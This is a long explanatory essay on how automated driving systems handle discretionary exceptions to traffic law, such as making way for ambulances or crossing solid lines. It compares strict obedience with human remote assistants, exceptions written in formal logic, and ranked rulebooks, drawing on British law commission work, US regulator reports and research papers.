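# Discretionary judgement in automated driving systems and how to hold it to account

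## Why driving needs judgement, and what counts as abusing it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving for sustained periods, without a human watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators also use, applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 of its automation scale. At Level 3, a person may look away but has to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person as long as it stays within set conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive wherever a human can. Level 2 products, which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, leave the judgement to the driver and fall outside the term. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also excludes them.

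The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which a developer has designed an ADS. By setting this domain, the developer settles some questions of judgement before the car sets off. If pavements lie outside the domain, the car will not mount one to make room for a fire engine, however strong the reason. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, report that the British motor industry's trade association would rather redesign roads than extend the domain to pavements, though it accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort until emergency vehicles can warn cars directly by radio.

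Human drivers use judgement constantly, and traffic law depends on it. People disagree about how much of that latitude driving software should have. Some would make the car follow the rules and let people decide the exceptions, while others would write the exceptions down in advance. Reed and colleagues want public bodies to set a formula for weighing harms. A fourth proposal would hold the car to British law's existing standard of a careful and competent human driver. Whichever approach a country adopts, it needs a way to tell honest error from misuse, and someone to hold responsible for misuse.

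### Where the room for judgement comes from

Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, note that legislators often leave traffic law vague deliberately, so that it can cover situations nobody listed. The British offence of driving without due care is one example. The CPS's *Road Traffic*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines careless driving as driving below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. No statute gives the right speed for heavy rain on a road with a 60 mph limit. Under rule 125 of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official British guide to the rules of the road, the limit is only a maximum, and drivers should slow down when the weather makes that safer. They have to judge for themselves how much to slow down. Reed and colleagues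 observe that an ADS could keep its lane, stay within the limit and leave a proper gap in bad weather and still fall short of due care.

Car makers have little experience of rules that require judgement. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, use brakes as an example. A detailed technical directive governs how manufacturers design and build them, and engineers can follow it without much interpretation. Drivers must brake when necessary to prevent a collision and must not brake needlessly when that might cause one, which takes knowledge of the road and the people on it. The maker of an automated driving system has to satisfy both bodies of law.

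Rules can also conflict. The Highway Code requires drivers to obey signals from police officers (rule 105) and all traffic lights (rule 109), and neither rule mentions the other. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, a driver cannot obey both. Zhang and colleagues treat following the officer as a sometimes necessary departure from the rules. A clear order of precedence would help, but the driver would still have to work out whether the person in the road is an officer and whether the wave was meant for the driver's lane. Zhang and colleagues report that in Phoenix in 2023, a driverless Waymo robotaxi did not follow an officer's directions to detour around a parade, possibly because the system could not recognise the hand signals. Traffic came to a halt, and neither the officer nor the passengers knew what to do.

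Sometimes a rule is clear and applies, but following it would do harm. For example, a car may be halfway past a lorry when an oncoming vehicle appears, and the surest way back to its own side may be to exceed the speed limit for a few seconds. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever speed. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published answers. Some respondents would allow speeding to finish overtaking, and one suggestion was to cap the excess at 5 or 10 seconds. Others replied that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that needs excessive speed, or should abandon it. That is a good objection to software that plans its overtaking badly, but it is weaker when the danger comes from someone else's driving, which software cannot fully predict.

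### Legal and illegal discretionary actions

Zhang and colleagues, who went on to test how people assign blame for discretionary actions, define them as manoeuvres that a driver performs after evaluating the specific situation, to keep people safe, improve traffic flow, or both. A legal discretionary action is out of the ordinary, but the law permits it if certain conditions hold and the driver judges that they do. Their example is crossing a broken white line to get round an obstruction. The law expressly forbids an illegal discretionary action. They give two UK examples, running a red light and straddling double solid white lines, and describe both as illegal "regardless of the circumstances".

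*The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* allow a driver to cross or straddle a solid line if doing so is safe and necessary for one of eight listed reasons. These include avoiding an accident, passing a stationary vehicle, complying with the direction of a constable in uniform, and passing a cyclist moving at no more than 10 mph.

Crossing the same line can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on the situation. Zhang and colleagues' distinction still holds if it is applied to the whole situation rather than to the road marking. But a car cannot tell which of its options are legal just by detecting lines. The driving system also has to estimate the cyclist's speed and decide whether crossing is "necessary", which the regulations give no way to measure.

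### An ambulance at a red light

Most of these difficulties can arise at a single junction. A driverless car is first in the queue at a red light in Britain, where traffic keeps left. It has a double white line to its right, solid on the car's side, and a kerb and pavement to its left. An ambulance comes up behind with its siren on and cannot get past.

If the car waits, it obeys every signal and marking but delays the ambulance, which could harm the patient. Waiting may also be illegal, since the Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006 makes it an offence to obstruct or hinder an emergency vehicle. If the car rolls forward past the stop line, it disobeys the light. If it pulls out to the right, it crosses a solid line, and making way for an ambulance is not among the eight permitted reasons, though a lawyer might argue that the siren falls under one of them, "circumstances outside the control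 of the driver". Rule 145 of The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency. This may well be an emergency, but under rule 219, in the Code's *Road users requiring extra care*, drivers making way for emergency vehicles should "avoid mounting the kerb".

The same rule contains the nearest thing to an official answer, which is that drivers should let the ambulance pass "while complying with all traffic signs". The ambulance service for south-east England (SECAmb) likewise advises drivers, in *Be Blue Light Aware*, not to let an emergency vehicle past if they would have to break the law to do so. Reed and colleagues, however, write that human drivers can use their discretion to go through a red light for an ambulance. That may describe what many people do, but it does not match the British guidance. A developer who copied this behaviour would be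 programming cars to do what the ambulance service asks drivers not to do.

### What changes when software has the discretion

A person at that light would decide in a second or two, and probably nobody would review the choice. An ADS also evaluates the scene, but people have made part of the decision beforehand. Reed and colleagues describe a common design in which trained networks recognise objects and handle routine control, while explicit rules keep the car's behaviour within limits such as those set by law. Engineers choose how certain the system must be that it has detected a siren, how much risk it may take in moving, and whether crossing a solid line is forbidden or only weighed against other considerations. They have time to think and colleagues to consult, so the allowance people make for a driver who panicked does not obviously extend to them.

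A choice written into driving software applies to every car that runs it. An impatient driver who creeps over stop lines endangers one junction at a time, but if 2,000 cars have the same fault and each crosses a stop line once a day, the fleet does it 730,000 times a year. One update can also correct every car, which policing has never done for human drivers.

The other difference is that an automated car stores its location, speed, acceleration and braking. Human drivers regularly break traffic law, usually without legal consequence, because no officer sees them or the officer lets it go. McLachlan and colleagues trace this leniency to the early days of motoring, when traffic law grew so complex that it threatened to make every driver a criminal, and the police acquired wide discretion as a result. Reed and colleagues point out that an automated car's data makes every breach of a speed limit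 identifiable, however small and perhaps as it happens. This raises the question of whether prosecutors should bring a charge each time and how that would affect the courts. But speed and location data can show that a car broke a rule without showing why.

### Misjudgement and abuse

Purpose separates misjudgement from abuse, though the two can look identical to a bystander. Misjudgement is using discretion wrongly but for its proper purpose, as when the software mistakes a car alarm for a siren and moves the car over the solid line to make room for an ambulance that isn't there. Abuse is using discretion for a purpose it wasn't granted for, such as saving time. It also covers any design, setting or report that enables or hides such use.

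The outcome doesn't distinguish misjudgement from abuse either. Zhang and colleagues imagine a car that assesses a lane change as safe, moves over for an emergency vehicle, and collides with another vehicle that unexpectedly rolls backwards. That may be bad luck rather than misjudgement or abuse. Running a red light to save forty seconds is an abuse even if the junction is empty.

In places, British law already takes a driver's purpose into account. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver charged with taking a vehicle onto a footpath is not convicted if they prove they did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Respondents to the Law Commission drew much the same distinction for automated cars. Reed and colleagues found that a majority would let an automated car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so at low speed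 to make way for an emergency vehicle. Only about a third would let it mount the kerb to keep traffic moving.

Software has no motive that a court can punish, but the people who build, configure, assist and report on it have purposes of their own, and any of them could abuse the discretion that a legislature meant for emergencies.

A developer could tune the system to cross a red light on hearing a faint siren two streets away, because shorter trips earn more money. It is hard to separate proper use from abuse here, because Zhang and colleagues define traffic flow as a proper purpose and a developer can describe almost any saving of time as flow. It helps to ask whose time the manoeuvre saves. Passing a broken-down van clears the road for everyone behind it, whereas regularly crossing in the last moment of a red light mainly benefits the company's own passengers. Doubtful tuning does not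 always come from greed. Developers told Reed and colleagues that they want clear guidance on hard cases and do not want to decide them alone.

A user could choose an aggressive setting, if the manufacturer offers one. In 2017 Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "Ethical Knob" that would let an occupant choose an altruistic mode, an impartial mode or an egoistic mode that favours the people inside the car. Reed and colleagues oppose the idea because the egoistic mode could lead to a pedestrian's death, and because developers would still have to decide what each mode does. Milder settings could also be abused. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a car should accept more risk when its passenger urgently needs a hospital. If the car had a button for such emergencies, a passenger who was late for a flight could press it too.

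Many driverless cars can call on a remote assistant, who advises the car or authorises a manoeuvre but does not steer it continuously. An assistant with a backlog of stuck cars could approve a shortcut over a solid line and falsely enter "obstruction" as the reason. The fleet operator could go further and delete the recording, or falsely tell the police that the car was making way for an ambulance. The false report would be an abuse even if the manoeuvre itself was an honest misjudgement, for example because the software misidentified a siren.

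## The case for strict obedience, with people deciding the exceptions

One answer to the ambulance at the red light is that the car should never break a traffic rule by itself. It should wait, and if someone has to cross the line, a person should make that decision and answer for it. London's Metropolitan Police took this view in one of the 178 responses analysed in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019). They wanted developers to program every vehicle to obey the law, and considered any deviation "a matter solely for the user-in-charge". The Commissions use this term for a person in the vehicle who is qualified and fit to take over but is not driving while the ADS is engaged.

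Supporters of strict obedience can agree that a careful driver would sometimes break the rules by crossing a lane line, and still object to software making that choice. A court can ask a driver why they crossed and punish the driver if the reason is bad, whereas a company that programs its fleet to cross has decided without knowing the circumstances. Strict obedience would also make abuse easier to spot, because every breach without a person's approval would be a fault. Investigators would not have to work out whether the car was helping an ambulance or shortening a trip.

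### The consultation

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had asked their questions about speeding and pavements in an earlier paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018). The speeding question concerned only the margin above the limit that police tolerate. British police guidance suggests a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

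Of the 123 respondents who addressed speeding, about 60 would never allow it. A similar number would allow it in some cases, though none wanted cars to go much faster than the limit on today's ordinary roads. Of 124 respondents, narrow majorities would let a car mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle (70) or to avoid a collision (64), but only 46 would let it do so to keep traffic moving.

The respondents chose to write in, and manufacturers, lawyers and transport consultants were among the largest groups, so the counts are a poor guide to public opinion. The RAC, a motoring organisation, surveyed 2,201 motorists on its own panel and found much more support for speeding within the tolerance: 85% would allow it for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit, and 68% to maintain traffic flow. Pedestrians may see things differently. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland,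 80% thought automated cars should never mount the pavement.

### Speed limits

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), which opposed any speeding, told the Commissions that the police margin reflects the limited accuracy of enforcement equipment and a policy of concentrating on serious offences. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, added that it allowed for old speedometers and short lapses of attention. Neither allowance applies to a car that measures its speed continuously and does not get distracted. The Crown Prosecution Service said that tolerances concern enforcement and do not permit anyone to drive above the limit.

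Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, predicted that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. If the law let automated cars do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, a manufacturer that kept its cars to 30 would offer slower journeys than its rivals. A car also carries about 36% more kinetic energy into a crash at 35 mph than at 30.

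In favour of allowing some speeding, the engineering firm Amey gave a motorway version of the overtaking case, in which a broken-down lorry blocks the overtaking lane ahead. But the car could often brake and drop back behind the vehicle it was passing, so the example only justifies speeding if following traffic has closed that gap. Avoiding sharp braking where the limit drops is an even weaker reason to speed, because a car that knows the limit ahead can slow down early. Transport Canada argued more convincingly that differences in speed between vehicles can themselves cause collisions, so an obedient car among speeding drivers might add some risk, at least while most cars have human drivers.

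Even a speed limit needs interpretation. The Commissions described an American experiment in which a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour, and 52 programmers then wrote code to count the violations in the recorded data. Their totals ranged from 0 to 932. Much of the difference came from how they treated small excesses and how they separated one offence from the next. So someone would have to define compliance before programmers could build it into a car, and a regulator is better placed to do that than programmers working separately.

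### Pavements

The hardest case for the strict position is a child who runs into the road too suddenly for the car to stop. Some developers told the Commissions that the car should brake and never swerve onto the pavement, even if the pavement looks empty. One person the Commissions consulted compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails to avoid someone on the track.

Unlike a tram, however, a car can swerve. The Commissions noted that no prosecutor would charge a human driver for swerving in this situation, and that failing to swerve could even count as careless or dangerous driving. They compared this with the position of public officials, who are legally expected to consider each case and not apply a policy too rigidly. One developer thought the car should weigh the downsides of each option, which is the idea behind the goal functions others propose.

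Supporters of obedience replied that swerving onto the pavement rarely helps. Transport Systems Catapult expected that, on urban roads with a 30 mph limit, it would be the best course only in extremely rare cases. The car's sensors may not cover the pavement well enough to detect someone stepping out of a shop, and hitting the kerb could burst a tyre or make the car hard to control. PACTS pointed out that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have nothing around them to absorb a collision. Banning cars from swerving onto the pavement would let people walk there without worrying that one might do so. This matters most to people who cannot move away quickly or may not notice a car approaching.

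These reasons are strong against swerving at speed, but much weaker against rolling slowly onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass. The road safety charity Brake would never allow sudden manoeuvres onto pavements, but it accepted slow ones for emergency vehicles if the developer had shown they were safe. The strict position can accommodate that distinction by having a person decide whenever there is time to ask one, and otherwise having the car brake and stay on the road.

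Predictability also favours obedience. Reed and colleagues point out that people who expect automated cars always to stop at red lights could be surprised by one that doesn't. But they cite a finding that other vehicles struck automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones, probably in part because of where and when the automated cars stopped. Following the rules does not make a car predictable to drivers who expect it to bend them. Pedestrians may also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. In one trial that the Commissions cited, people knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours.

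### A person on board

Several respondents, including PACTS, the Automobile Association and the Crown Prosecution Service, thought the user-in-charge should take over to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic moving. This gives the decision to someone who can see the road and whom a court can hold responsible. However, the handover is slow if that person has been reading or watching a film. Reed and colleagues warn that the system would have to promptly detect when it needed a human and then hand over safely, which researchers have long found difficult. Requesting a handover also takes judgement, because the system will not make the request if it fails to recognise the ambulance.

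Transport Systems Catapult expected most of these scenarios to be solved by the time cars no longer needed a user-in-charge, but robotaxis came into use before that happened. Their passengers may be unable to drive, so companies rely on people outside the vehicle.

### How a remote request works

In early 2026, seven American companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the helpers at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

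Motional's letter gives the most detailed description of a request. A robotaxi reaches a blocked pick-up area, detects that the situation is unusual and comes to a safe stop. It then contacts an agent in Las Vegas, sending information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The driving system then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

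May Mobility's arrangement is the closest to the strict position. Its agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Waymo uses people more for a second opinion. According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A country that wanted people to decide the exceptions would have to go further and require the car to get approval before it broke a rule, however confident it was.

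### The helper's powers

For the strict position to work, helpers need to be able to correct how the car has interpreted a scene, choose between routes and approve a specific breach for a stated reason, such as crossing a line to let an ambulance pass. They do not need the power to suspend a rule for the rest of the trip. Each approval should carry the helper's name, since the arrangement is meant to make a person answerable for the decision. Aurora already links each recorded session to the specialist who handled it.

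Companies differ on whether remote operators may drive a car directly. Motional and May Mobility rule it out. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, if the car is stationary or barely moving when the operator takes over. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. Direct control could clear a blocked lane sooner than sending staff to the car. But it also makes the remote operator the driver for those few metres, so a poor connection becomes more dangerous.

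An employer can quickly withdraw an agent's powers. Waymo limits each agent's account to the kinds of request the agent is qualified to handle. It removes that certification immediately after a mistake, and the agent must retrain before returning to live work. May Mobility rebuilds mishandled sessions as simulations, counsels the agent, and dismisses agents who keep making errors. But these are the employer's decisions, and employers also care about speed. Waymo assesses agents on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional looks at how long they take to resolve a request. An agent under that pressure has a reason to approve a doubtful manoeuvre and move on to the next car. A regulator could counter this by auditing the breaches that agents approve and suspending a whole category of approvals if the same error kept happening. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance,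 though California adopted rules for remote staff in 2026.

### When the helper is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past with the stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

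In this case the car was right to wait, and the human agent's answer set it moving. The agent got a fact wrong rather than knowingly granting an exception, and the car went on as if the rule did not apply. On the evidence so far this looks like misjudgement rather than abuse, although the NTSB had yet to determine the probable cause when it published its account in March. Waymo had announced a recall a month before the incident to update the software of 3,067 cars, but better software helps little if the car then accepts a wrong answer from a person.

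All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) treats the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The doubt is fair, but the companies were mainly describing a check for physical danger. A car can find a clear path past a school bus and still break the law by taking it. Under strict obedience, the car would also need a legal check, such as a second agent's confirmation before it passed anything that might be a loading school bus.

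The senator's staff also criticise Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The staff may be right to worry about how well these agents know local American road rules, but that does not explain this error, since the agent was in Michigan.

Remote staff seem better suited to slower tasks after a car has stopped. After a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

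### Cars that wait in the road

Senator Markey's office worries about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. Waymo reports a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car needs permission to cross a line. The wait for a helper and the time the helper takes to understand the scene matter more.

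Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when requests are spread out, but in a power cut every car that reaches a dark traffic light could send the same request. If 350 cars requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last cars would wait two minutes before anyone looked at their requests, even if all 70 agents were free. Outsiders cannot judge how much spare capacity the companies have, because all seven that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help.

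A lost connection makes the problem worse. Motional, Nuro and Waymo design their cars to stop or find somewhere safe to pull over if they lose contact. That may protect the passengers, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalling in junctions and blocking emergency vehicles during a San Francisco blackout. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a Waymo car.

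Supporters of strict obedience can reply that these are failures of staffing and planning, which regulators could address without giving the software more discretion. Regulators could limit the number of cars per helper, require crews nearby, and make companies withdraw cars when the queue grows too long. Zoox already reduces the number of robotaxis in service when its helpers are too busy. This reply is convincing for ordinary congestion, but less so for a citywide emergency, when the network may fail and the crews may be stuck in the same traffic.

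They can also argue that cars will need less help as they improve. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now, though these shares do not show that the total number of interactions fell. Motional also says that the plans its agents review can become training data, so that cars need less help in future. This is a problem for the strict position, because software trained on approved exceptions may later make the same choices without human approval, and nobody will have decided that it should have that discretion.

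### What the Commissions recommended

The Law Commissions did not adopt strict obedience. They concluded in 2019 that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation, and that developers could not realistically specify a car's behaviour in every scenario. They suggested a forum modelled on a working group in Singapore, where developers and regulators meet under an independent chair. The forum would discuss questions such as when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement, and report back to the public.

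*Summary of Law Commission recommendations*, by the British law firm Addleshaw Goddard, lists a forum of this kind among the Commissions' final proposals, published in 2022. The forum would consider changes to road rules and advise the government. The Commissions also recommended that the user-in-charge should be immune from liability for traffic offences while the car is driving itself. A user who took over and mounted the kerb to let an ambulance pass would still answer for that choice, but not for one the system had made.

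## The case for exceptions written in advance

Supporters of written exceptions would have the car obey the ordinary rules by default. They would list the grounds on which it may depart from them, the conditions for each, and which rule takes priority when two conflict. This list would not have to be the complete digital highway code that the Law Commissions thought nobody could write. With it, the car could pass a broken-down van without waiting for a remote assistant, because people would have decided beforehand when passing is acceptable.

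A list also makes abuse easier to define. When a car crosses a solid line, either it met the conditions of a listed exception or it didn't. A regulator can also read the list before the car goes on the road. A company that wanted its cars to cross lines to save time would have to include that in the list or disguise it as something else.

### Exceptional driving principles

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) derives a short list of grounds from American law. It addresses two kinds of conflict. In the first, a driver's duty of care to a road user conflicts with the traffic code, as when a pedestrian steps out and the driver can get round them only by crossing a double yellow line. In the second, duties to two road users conflict, as when swerving round the pedestrian would endanger an oncoming driver.

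Under their Principle 0, the car must keep a strict duty of care to every road user and never breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Principle 1 lets the car break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and the departure breaches no duty to anyone else. Otherwise the car follows explicit rules (Principle 2A). Where a rule needs interpretation, the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable (Principle 2B). For example, if the law allows drivers to cross into the opposing lane to avoid an "obstruction", the software may count a double-parked vehicle as one.

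Principle 1 follows the defence of necessity, in which a driver admits breaking the law but argues there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's standard jury instructions require, among other things, that the danger was real and imminent, that the driver did not intentionally cause it, and that the harm avoided outweighs the harm done. Courts have also clarified particular rules. A Texas appeal court held that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist, if that is prudent. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that developers can work from existing law, but they admit that such a ruling is binding only in its own state and that few traffic cases reach an appeal court.

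The planner is the software that chooses the car's path over roughly the next ten seconds. It applies the principles by drawing three zones around the car. When someone enters the outer zone, the car may have to brake or steer uncomfortably. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, which can vary with speed, weather and the type of road user. Anything that enters the inner zone, at or just beyond the bodywork, counts as a collision. If the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a path in this order:

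1. A path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps everyone outside the middle zone.
2. A path that avoids the collision and obeys the code, but lets the hazard itself come inside the middle zone.
3. A path that avoids the collision by breaking the code, provided that nobody else enters the middle zone and the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end.
4. Failing all of these, the hardest braking and steering available to soften the collision, still without bringing anyone else into the middle zone.

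If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop and the opposing lane is empty, the third step lets the car cross the double yellow line and come back. If a vehicle is approaching in that lane, the car stays on its own side, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues defend this outcome because it keeps uninvolved people out of the crash and spares engineers from comparing the worth of two lives. But the middle zone is wider than the collision zone, so the principles, taken literally, forbid a swerve that would miss both the pedestrian and the oncoming vehicle if the car would pass too close to that vehicle. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an oversized zone can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, so how well the principles work depends heavily on how large the developer makes it.

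These principles do not help the ambulance stuck at the red light. No collision is imminent and the signal is explicit, so the car waits, as it would under strict obedience. The necessity defence is broader. Florida's instructions refer to significant harm to a person, and D'Amato and colleagues themselves quote a Californian judgment about reckless driving on the way to a hospital. But they interpret harm as a collision, which a planner can predict. If a developer thinks a rule hinders traffic without improving safety, D'Amato and colleagues want the developer to raise it with regulators rather than let the car choose which laws to follow.

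### Rules that defeat other rules

Before software can apply an exception, someone has to write it as conditions the software can check. One notation for this is defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the rules state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only if no stronger rule overrides it.

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, uses Dutch law to show how such rules would work. One article obliges drivers to keep right. Another lifts that obligation in a motorway traffic jam, and it overrides the first because it is more specific. A third obliges drivers to follow the directions of authorised officials, which Dutch law expressly ranks above signs and rules. If an official waves the car out of the right-hand lane, the car derives a duty to leave it, whether or not there is a jam.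 The British Highway Code rules on officers and traffic lights give no such ranking.

A programmer can store the rules separately and rank them, or write the exceptions into each rule, as in "keep right unless there is a jam or an official directs otherwise". Separate rules are closer to the statute. For design work, Prakken favours converting them into rules with the exceptions written in, because engineers can then link a particular behaviour to a particular rule.

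In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic. They tested in simulated scenarios whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe, and had experts interpret the simulations.

Many traffic rules also depend on the order and timing of events, which temporal logic expresses with operators such as "always" and "until". Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use it to add an exception to the German red-light rule. In words, their formula is:

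*Always: if the car is at a junction and the light is red, then either it stands behind the stop line, or a priority vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line.*

Each term then needs a measurable definition. The car counts as stopped at speeds up to 0.1 metres per second. Manas and Paschke define "in front" as within 1 metre in the same lane, and "behind" in a similar way. With that 1-metre limit, an ambulance waiting two metres back would not trigger the exception. Their formula also doesn't check whether the ambulance's lights or siren are on, though they note that it may need to.

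A car that stays put also satisfies this formula, so the formula permits making way without requiring it. Yet Manas and Paschke treat staying put as a violation in their tests. Whoever writes an exception has to decide whether it permits the car to act or requires it to. Deontic logic has the advantage of making programmers state which they mean.

Lawyers and regulators can only review exceptions they can read. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) therefore encode the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. In their simulation, an ordinary car that enters a junction on red commits a "punishable" violation, while an ambulance commits a "mitigated" one. Their example has no exception for a car that moves forward to let the ambulance through.

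### A stalled vehicle and a solid line

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, illustrate layered exceptions with a car that may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". Two rules can express this once checkable conditions replace the word "caution":

- Rule 1: the car must not cross a solid line.
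- Rule 2: the car may cross a solid line if a stalled vehicle blocks its lane, the oncoming lane is clear and its own speed is low.

Rule 2 outranks rule 1. The similar British exception for stationary vehicles asks only that crossing be safe and necessary.

Rule 1 applies whenever there is a solid line. The car then tries to establish the three conditions of rule 2. If it establishes all three, the rules conflict, and the car can cross because rule 2 ranks higher. Otherwise, rule 2 does not apply and the prohibition stands.

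| Stalled vehicle blocks the lane | Oncoming lane is clear | Speed is low | What the car derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Rule 2 defeats rule 1, so the car may cross. |
| False | Any | Any | Only rule 1 applies. The car stays in lane, perhaps behind a queue. |
| True | False | Any | Only rule 1 applies. The car waits for a gap. |
| True | True | False | Only rule 1 applies for now. The car slows down and checks again. |
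| Uncertain | True | True | Rule 1 stands. The car waits to see whether the vehicle moves. |
| True | Uncertain | True | Rule 1 stands. The car looks for a better view without leaving its lane. |
| True | True | Uncertain | Rule 1 stands. The car slows until it is sure of its speed. |

The car stays in its lane if any condition is false or uncertain. An uncertain condition is also a reason to gather more information, unless another condition is definitely false, because the car would then stay in its lane either way.

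This safe default depends on careful wording. If a programmer writes the second condition as "no oncoming vehicle detected", a car facing a blind bend will detect nothing and so be allowed to cross. The condition should require the car to detect that the lane is clear for as far as it needs.

That distance depends on the third condition. Suppose the car has to travel 30 metres on the wrong side, and an oncoming vehicle could appear at 30 mph. At 10 mph the manoeuvre takes about 6.7 seconds, in which the other vehicle covers 90 metres, so the car needs a clear view of at least 120 metres. At 20 mph it needs only about 75. If a bend limits the view to 80 metres, defining "low speed" as 10 mph would stop the car from passing, while defining it as 20 mph would let it pass with about 5 metres to spare. Whoever writes the exception has to set the speed and the viewing distance together, because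 going slower keeps the car on the wrong side for longer and so isn't always safer.

Two rules are also too few. When a school bus stops in the lane to pick up children, a car could mistake it for a stalled vehicle. If the oncoming lane were clear and the car were moving slowly, the two rules would permit it to pass, which is illegal in Texas. The programmer would need a third rule, ranked above rule 2, that forbids passing a loading school bus.

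### Ranked rules and the least serious violation

Permissions and prohibitions are less helpful when every available path breaks some rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for such cases that they used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the seriousness of the breach. The score for speeding might be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its maximum excess speed. For hitting a person, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

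A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which *x* scores better. When the ranking is complete, the car compares paths on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. It therefore always has a best option, even if every option is bad. With a goal function, by contrast, a large enough time saving can outweigh a small risk.

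A small change in the ranking of rules can alter what the car does. Censi and colleagues imagine an obstacle in the road and put the rule against getting stuck at the top. If staying in lane ranks next, the car squeezes past within its lane, but if keeping a safe distance from obstacles ranks above staying in lane, it crosses the lane boundary. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that ranks its rules about lane lines above its rule about minimum speed. In one test, the car stopped rather than change lanes. With that ranking and no further exception, a car behind an abandoned van could wait indefinitely.

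The written exception in rule 2 lets a car pass the stalled vehicle without breaking any rule. Under a rulebook, the car breaks a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, and the developer's ranking does not make that lawful. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public discussion and leave developers to fill in the rest.

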